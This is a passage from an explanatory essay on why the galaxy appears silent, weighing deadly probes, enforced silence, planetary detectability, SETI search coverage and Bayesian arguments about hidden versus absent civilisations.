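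The sky could also be quiet because broadcasts are brief or narrow. In *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, Grimaldi (2026) calculates how many signals should have reached Earth in the 65 years since the first search. The calculation adds those 65 years to the length of each signal. If a civilisation arose every year and 1% of them broadcast for 30 years, an average of 0.95 signals would have reached Earth, with a 39% chance that none had. If each broadcast covered only a thousandth of the sky, even the 20 signals in the table would fall to 0.02.

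*Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection* (Grimaldi, 2023) assumes that no signal has crossed Earth in 60 years. If so, the galaxy probably produces fewer than one to five new signals a century, depending on the prior assumptions. This limit applies only to civilisations that broadcast, so it doesn't restrict how many never do.

### Deadly probes

In Brin's "deadly probes" scenario, self-replicating probes spread through the galaxy and destroy any civilisation they find. Only one civilisation has to build them, and Brin suggests in *Xenology* that it might release them by accident.

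The variety behind the uniformity objection also counts against it, because the more varied civilisations are, the more likely it is that one of them does something terrible. If each of 1,000 civilisations has a 1% chance of releasing deadly probes, at least one almost certainly will. Brin concluded in 1983, as quoted in Science Frontiers, that deadly probes were one of only two hypotheses wholly consistent with both observation and non-exclusiveness.

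The main difficulty with this scenario is that Earth has survived. In a 2013 game-theoretic analysis, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong concluded that even slowly replicating probes capable of destroying civilisations elsewhere would very probably have destroyed humanity already. Probes that attack only in response to radio signals are harder to rule out. Humanity has been sending out radio waves for about a century, so a probe more than 50 light-years away has not had time to detect them and get here.

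The probes would also have to remain reliable for a very long time. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Interstellar Probes* (2019) considers whether copying errors could turn some self-replicating probes into predators that eat the others, leaving too few for us to notice. It applies ecologists' predator-prey equations to a network of stars and concludes that so many prey probes can survive that this is "in effect not a solution at all" (quoted in Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, 2021). The study is about probes that destroy other probes rather than civilisations, but it suggests that predators would not necessarily clear the galaxy of everything conspicuous.

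### Enforced silence

A dominant power or a treaty could also keep civilisations quiet, as in the zoo hypothesis. Hair argued in 2011 that the first civilisation might have had the galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years, long enough to set the rules for everyone who came later.

Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, replies that influence travels no faster than light. If one civilisation arises 10,000 years after another and 30,000 light-years away, it has 20,000 years to develop its own customs before it hears from the older one. Forgan simulated a sparsely populated galaxy 30 times and checked whether each civilisation could send a signal to the next before that one could listen. In every run, at least one civilisation could not, which broke the chain of influence.

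Two civilisations that cannot reach each other may still be linked by an older one that can reach both. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, therefore grouped each civilisation with an earlier one that could have influenced it from the start. With 500 civilisations, a single group formed only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average. Forgan concludes that a galaxy-wide club would probably need all civilisations to last much longer than a million years and to arise close together in time. Otherwise there would be several "Galactic Cliques" with different customs. The cliques could still agree on a policy after they met, though Forgan thinks it more likely that somebody would have to impose one.

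*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) suggests that Earth might lie in a zone that just one civilisation controls, so the others would not have to agree. This could explain the lack of visitors, because that civilisation could turn them away. It explains the lack of signals less well, because a broadcast from outside the zone would still reach Earth unless somebody blocked it.

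It is also unclear why nobody can see the enforcer. To silence broadcasters within 200 years, it would need stations within 100 light-years of every possible sender, just as the hunters would. If it hides because it fears a stronger civilisation, it is not dominant, and the stronger civilisation could ignore its rules. Otherwise, it hides by choice. Brin imagined a kindly version, in which the galaxy is like a nursery where "adults speak softly" to avoid disturbing the child. Hiding by choice requires only one civilisation to make an unusual choice, but it must keep to that choice for billions of years, a difficulty Hart raised about the inhabitants of Vega.

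A rule can deter newcomers only if they know about it. Any enforcer within 40 light-years would have had time to notice Earth's radio waves and send a warning, but none has come. Perhaps the rule forbids older civilisations from contacting newcomers but lets newcomers transmit, in which case newcomers' signals should sometimes reach Earth.

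## Whether hiding is possible, and what the searches show

In the models of silence, a civilisation can largely choose how likely it is to be found. But its planet can reveal it even if it sends no message, and some of the evidence is far older than the civilisation.

### What gives a planet away

Earth showed signs of life, which astronomers call biosignatures, for billions of years before anyone here could have hidden them. Cortellesi points out that the early atmosphere held about a thousand times more methane than today's. Oxygen may have been detectable from other stars for only the last tenth of the planet's history, but ozone, which forms from oxygen and absorbs ultraviolet light strongly, would have revealed that oxygen for roughly two billion years.

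Technology produces further detectable signs. Engines and power stations release nitrogen dioxide, industry makes chlorofluorocarbons that hardly occur in nature, and nearly all energy used ends up as waste heat. A more advanced civilisation might build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures much of its star's light and re-emits the energy as infrared radiation. Wright (2021) notes in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that such a sphere might keep giving off heat long after its builders were gone. A civilisation that wanted to hide would therefore have to remove its abandoned structures too.

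In *Earth Detecting Earth* (2025), Sheikh, Huston and colleagues worked out from how far away humanity's best instruments, including some still in development, could detect Earth's technology.

| Trace | Greatest distance (light-years) |
|---|---|
| Radar for studying planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
| Radio signals to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Laser signals to spacecraft | 5.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air | 5.7 |
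| Mobile-phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |
| The extra warmth of Hong Kong | 0.0005 |

The nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so a civilisation there with our technology could not quite detect our phone networks. Only the two kinds of radio signal that we aim into space could be detected beyond the closest stars. Even the figure for nitrogen dioxide overstates how detectable we are now, because it uses the 1980 peak, which was two to three times today's level.

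The radar carries so far because it concentrates its power in a beam so narrow that few stars ever lie in its path. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, reports sending just over 85 hours of radar signals from a 70-metre dish in about 20 years.

Hiding from a civilisation with humanity's technology would therefore be fairly easy. By switching off its planetary radars, a civilisation would cut the greatest distance at which it could be detected from 12,000 light-years to 65. But it would also lose a good way of tracking asteroids, which would put its survival at some risk.

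Older civilisations would be much harder to hide from. The distance at which a radio telescope can pick up a signal grows with the square root of its collecting area. With 10,000 times the collecting area that Sheikh and colleagues assumed, a receiver could detect our phone networks from 400 light-years away. This is a serious problem for the argument from fear, because the civilisations most worth hiding from are also most likely to have such a receiver.

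### Silence as opting out

Cortellesi concludes that being detectable is the default, which makes SETI "an opt-out, not an opt-in game". A civilisation gives off signals even if it does nothing, and METI is only the most conspicuous kind. On this basis, Cortellesi restates the SETI paradox so that searches are hopeless only if everyone hides.

Hiding completely would take extraordinary effort. A civilisation would have to remove its pollutants, darken its cities and limit its waste heat. To conceal life itself, it might have to pump out hydrogen and carbon monoxide, gases that would make the planet look lifeless, and cover its vegetation, because chlorophyll has a recognisable colour. Cortellesi lists these measures to show that the case against METI leads to absurd policies. Like Zaitsev, Cortellesi thinks a message adds no special risk, because hostile neighbours could have found Earth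 long ago.

That conclusion goes too far, because detecting life on a planet does not show that it has technology. Suppose the galaxy has a billion living planets and 1,000 civilisations. Only one living planet in a million would have a civilisation, so an attacker interested only in technological rivals would learn very little from Earth's ozone, but would know from a message that Earth had one. Cortellesi also argues that every good case against METI is a case against SETI, but listening adds nothing to Earth's emissions, so it is consistent to listen and oppose sending.

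The point about defaults does affect the inequality that decides when hiding is better than broadcasting, (*b* − *h*)(*d* − *u*)*M* > *G* + *H*. The earlier example assumed that hiding cut the chance of detection from 0.10 to 0.01. If the planet's air and heat make it nearly as easy to detect as a broadcast would, hiding reduces that chance by far less. The table keeps the broadcaster's chance of detection at 0.100 and the extra risk of extinction from detection at 0.07.

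| Chance of detection when hiding | How many times larger than *G* + *H* the loss *M* must be |
|---|---|
| 0.010 | 159 |
| 0.050 | 286 |
| 0.090 | 1,430 |
| 0.099 | 14,300 |
| 0.100 | No loss is large enough |

If hiding lowers the chance only from 0.100 to 0.099, extinction must be about 14,000 times as bad as forgoing contact and making the effort to hide. Thorough hiding also takes more effort, which raises both *H* and the required loss.

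A civilisation can, however, hide some signs of itself and leave others. Suppose *M* is 1,000 units. Switching off a radar that adds 0.02 to the chance of detection is worthwhile if the civilisation loses less than 0.02 × 0.07 × 1,000, or 1.4 units, by doing so. Cleaning the air, if that lowers the chance by only 0.001, is worth at most 0.07 units. A reasonably fearful civilisation would therefore take only the measures whose benefit exceeds what it gives up, and it would remain visible to anyone with a good enough telescope.

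### Surveys of the whole galaxy

An old civilisation might explore the galaxy instead of waiting for signals. Vidal and colleagues cite estimates that an advanced species could explore the galaxy's disc in 50 million to one billion years, even with slow ships. Self-replicating probes would be quicker. About 86% of the galaxy's stars formed before the Sun, so there has been plenty of time. Ozone has been visible in Earth's atmosphere for two billion years, long enough for an explorer to have surveyed the disc, including Earth, between two and 40 times.

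A probe left behind in the Solar System would make hiding almost impossible. It could detect city lights from about 2,300 times the Earth–Sun distance, and the heat of Hong Kong from as far away as Neptune. To stay hidden, a new civilisation would have to conceal its first cities long before it thought of hiding, and without knowing about the probe.

Defenders of hiding can reply that nobody may have carried out such a survey, or that the surveyors may have noted Earth as a planet with microbes and moved on. They can also point out that hiding only has to work against those who would attack. But that leaves a rather narrow range of attackers against whom hiding would help. They must be able to destroy a civilisation across interstellar distances, or there would be no need to hide from them, and they must be unable or unwilling to keep watch on living planets, or hiding would fail. Such attackers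 are possible, since a weapon aimed at one star may be much easier to build than a network that monitors billions.

### Growth that is hard to conceal

Growth in energy use also makes hiding difficult. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. If that grew by 1% a year, it would reach 1% of the Sun's output in about 2,600 years, and the waste heat would be visible from far away. For all civilisations to stay hidden for millions of years, each would have to stop growing very early in its history.

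A civilisation could instead try to disguise its heat. A colder surface is harder to notice, but the heat it radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature, so halving the temperature means building 16 times the area to get rid of the same heat. The civilisation might also send its heat in directions where it believes nobody lives, spread itself thinly over many stars, or use little energy. None of this breaks any law of physics, but it does mean giving up resources that a less cautious neighbour could use to grow strong. The cautious civilisation would have to destroy such a neighbour early or hope that somebody else did.

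Astronomers may also have seen alien engineering and mistaken it for nature. Crawford quotes the novelist Stanisław Lem, who observed that the more natural explanations astrophysicists have, the harder it is to prove that anything is artificial. Crawford doubts that this explains the silence, because many activities would be obvious at once and some civilisations would want to be noticed.

### How much of the sky anybody has searched

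Even a civilisation that made no effort to hide might have escaped notice so far. Radio astronomers describe their task as searching a "cosmic haystack", whose dimensions include position in space, frequency, bandwidth, timing and signal strength. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) calculated that several large radio searches had together covered a fraction of it comparable to a hot tub or small swimming pool of water out of all the world's oceans. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) quotes an estimate based on somewhat different dimensions, ranging from 0.07 millilitres if a transmitter lasts 100 years to 2,100 litres if it lasts three billion.

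Newer surveys add to this slowly. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to watch the point in the sky directly opposite the Sun for signals timed to the midpoint of Earth's transit. Two large earlier surveys probably spent only about 0.0004% of their time on that point, by accident. Three pilot nights in 2023 found nothing. The full survey should take about four years and would cover between 5 × 10⁻²¹ and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ of the haystack, or roughly 7 to 40 litres of the oceans. Sheikh and colleagues add that no frequency has yet been searched thoroughly.

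The searches are less hopeless than these tiny fractions suggest. The fractions give every frequency and every region of space the same weight, although some are much more likely to contain a signal. And if signals are common, a search can find one after covering only a small part of the possibilities. Limits on the share of stars with a transmitter are more informative.

### What the null results exclude

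Over ten years, Margot's team has recorded more than 100 million candidate signals from the direction of some 70,000 stars and traced every one to human technology. Suppose a share *f* of stars have a transmitter that the telescope could detect. The chance that a sample of *n* stars includes none of them is about e^(−*fn*), which falls to 5% when *fn* is 3. Finding none therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that *f* is below 3/*n*. After allowing for signals that the software misses, Margot concludes that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have such a transmitter.

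This limit applies only to transmitters that are always on and appear at least as bright as about 2,300 Arecibo radars, although the search could detect a single Arecibo radar out to 415 light-years. If a beacon pointed at Earth only 1% of the time, the limit would be a hundred times weaker, at 0.63% of stars. Some null results also exclude less than they seem to because the search software can miss signals. Margot's team inserted 10,000 artificial signals into its data and recovered 94% of them, whereas a simulated version of a widely used method found only 6% to 25% of those whose frequency drifted quickly.

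Mason, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*, obtained a tighter limit by counting the background stars in the telescope's view during an earlier survey. They used a model of the galaxy to estimate that the survey's 1,229 fields contained 6.2 million stars. They conclude that at most about one star system in 100,000 within roughly 8,000 light-years has a powerful transmitter that is on nearly all the time.

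The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so if the limit of one in 100,000 held everywhere, there could still be a million such beacons. Suppose instead that there are 1,000, each always on, at a frequency the telescopes covered, and strong enough for the survey to detect anywhere in the galaxy. On average, 0.06 of them would be among the 6.2 million stars surveyed, so the survey would have a 94% chance of finding nothing. For that chance to fall to 1%, the galaxy would need about 75,000 of these beacons.

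Most searches also look for signals confined to a very narrow band of frequencies, because nature doesn't produce such signals. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) instead looked for stars within 326 light-years that gave off more radio energy than expected across a wide band. Of 51 convincing matches between a star and a radio source, 50 involved stars known to emit radio waves naturally, and in the last the source turned out not to be at the star. For a typical star, the search would have detected a steady transmitter only if it was at least a million times as strong as all of Earth's radio leakage, measured per unit of frequency. If leakage grows in proportion to energy use, even a civilisation using a whole planet's energy supply would have been about a thousand times too faint to detect.

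Coverage of the most promising stars is still patchy. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) finds that earlier radio searches, including those of more than a million stars, included few of the roughly 200,000 old Sun-like stars within about 650 light-years. Searches for very large structures rule out only extreme cases. Wright and colleagues cite a search of 100,000 galaxies that found none whose inhabitants were using more than 85% of the starlight.

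So nobody could yet have detected a twin of Earth, except by catching a brief radar transmission. Margot also thinks we are unlikely to pick up accidental signals, and that SETI will probably succeed only if somebody has built beacons. This weakens hiding as an explanation for the silence, because civilisations that took no precautions and merely didn't broadcast would look as silent to present telescopes as civilisations that had buried their cities.

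### Absent, hidden or loud

Finding no signals is evidence of their absence only to the extent that a search would have detected any that existed. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) examines how likely it is that astronomers would have seen at least one signal since SETI began, if a given number of signals from other civilisations now exist in the galaxy.

Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.4 that almost nobody is there, 0.1 that civilisations are numerous and hidden, and 0.5 that they are numerous and loud. Suppose also that a search is certain to find nothing in the first two cases. If civilisations are loud, a thorough search is assumed to have a 0.01 chance of finding nothing, and a weak search a 0.9 chance.

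Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed result under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the total of the products. For the thorough search, that total is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.505.

| Explanation | Before any search | After a thorough search finds nothing | After a weak search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody is there | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
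| Many and hidden | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Many and loud | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The thorough search nearly rules out loud civilisations and doubles the probability of hidden ones, while the weak search changes very little. After either search, absence is still four times as probable as hiding, because both explanations predict silence equally well. Anyone who believes in a dark forest after finding a silent sky must therefore have believed in it already or have other evidence for it.

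Silence slightly favours absence over hiding, because nobody hides perfectly. If a thorough search had a 20% chance of detecting hidden civilisations, finding nothing would raise the odds of absence over hiding from 4:1 to 5:1. Silence alone can't lower those odds, because it is at least as likely in an empty galaxy as under any other explanation.

The column that better fits our situation depends on what "loud" means. The calculation with 1,000 permanent beacons gave a 94% chance of finding nothing, which is close to the weak search. The results resemble the thorough search only if loud civilisations number in the tens of thousands and transmit constantly at enormous power.

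### Other reasons for a quiet sky

Civilisations may also exist without hiding and go undetected because they are short-lived, distant or faint. *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) assumes that the galaxy has a million Earth-like planets and that each produces one technological civilisation during the five billion years in which it can support life. If civilisations last *L* years, the average number alive at once is 1,000,000 × *L*/5,000,000,000. This equals one, meaning only us, when *L* is 5,000, so the paper gives 5,000 years as an upper limit on the typical lifetime.

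The limit is very sensitive to the number of planets. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million plausible, which would put the limit anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500. It also depends on the assumption that we are alone at present, which the searches have not established. Rahvar and Rouhani mistakenly argue that any signal sent from anywhere in the galaxy in the last 100,000 years should be reaching us now. A broadcast from 1,000 light-years away that stopped 2,000 years ago finished passing Earth 1,000 years ago.

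Distance could be a less dramatic explanation for the silence. If one civilisation arises each year and lasts 1,000 years, as Crawford imagines, a thousand would exist at any time. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, perhaps beyond the reach of present searches. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes "mundanity", the idea that a modest number of civilisations exist and that none has the technology or desire to build vast engineering projects or powerful, long-lasting beacons.

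These rival explanations affect the calculation because they also predict silence. Suppose the starting probability of loud civilisations is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the 0.3 difference goes to civilisations that are faint or far away. After a thorough search finds nothing, the probability of hidden civilisations is 0.12 instead of 0.20. Life itself may also be rare, or intelligence may rarely develop from it, and in either case we would expect an empty galaxy.

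### Observations that could tell them apart

Since silence can't separate these explanations, only some other kind of observation could.

| Observation | What it would favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Radio leakage or industrial gases, but no beacons | Civilisations that neither broadcast nor hide | Their beacons may be brief or point elsewhere |
| Waste heat from large structures | Civilisations that grow without fear | The builders may be long dead |
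| Signs of a strike | The argument from fear | A natural disaster might look similar |
| Many living planets without technology | Hiding, or life that rarely becomes technological | It doesn't separate these two |
| Artificial particles in lunar soil | Civilisations that once travelled in space | It doesn't show where they are now |

Finding leaked signals but no beacons would be the strongest evidence against the dark forest and the most encouraging result for the argument from cost. It would show that a civilisation had not bothered to hide and had survived at least long enough for us to detect it. One example would not prove that the galaxy was safe, since that civilisation, like ours, might just not have attracted attention yet. But a hundred long-lived examples would be hard to explain if detection usually led to attack.

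A strike might appear as a planet whose lights and industrial gases vanished within a few years, or as a burst of energy with no natural cause. The chance of detecting one depends on how long its traces last. If there were one strike a century somewhere in the galaxy and each left traces for ten years, a perfect survey would have a 10% chance of seeing one at a given moment. If the traces lasted 1,000 years, those of about ten strikes would be visible at any time.

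Finding inhabited but quiet planets is a more realistic prospect, because astronomers are already building telescopes to look for life. Crawford suggests that many rich biospheres but no technology could hint at hidden civilisations. To estimate how strong the hint might be, suppose the earlier 0.4 probability of an empty galaxy consists of 0.3 for life being rare and 0.1 for life being common but almost never technological. Finding that life was common would rule out the 0.3, leaving 0.1 for an empty galaxy and 0.1 for hidden civilisations. The odds would shift from 4 to 1 in favour of an empty galaxy to even. This assumes that hidden civilisations leave their biospheres visible. If they mask those as well, a galaxy full of them might look lifeless.

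This approach has had one small trial. After a disputed report that the planet K2-18b has a gas linked to life, observers at two sites listened for signals from it and, according to Vidal and colleagues, found no good candidates. Nobody knows whether anything lives there, so we can conclude little from its silence so far.

Crawford's other suggestion is to look for debris that a civilisation could not retrieve even if it later went silent. Any species that works in space produces debris, and the pressure of starlight pushes the smallest specks out between the stars. Some may have drifted into the Solar System over its 4.5 billion years and settled in the Moon's soil, where a search for micron-sized grains of unusual alloys might find them.
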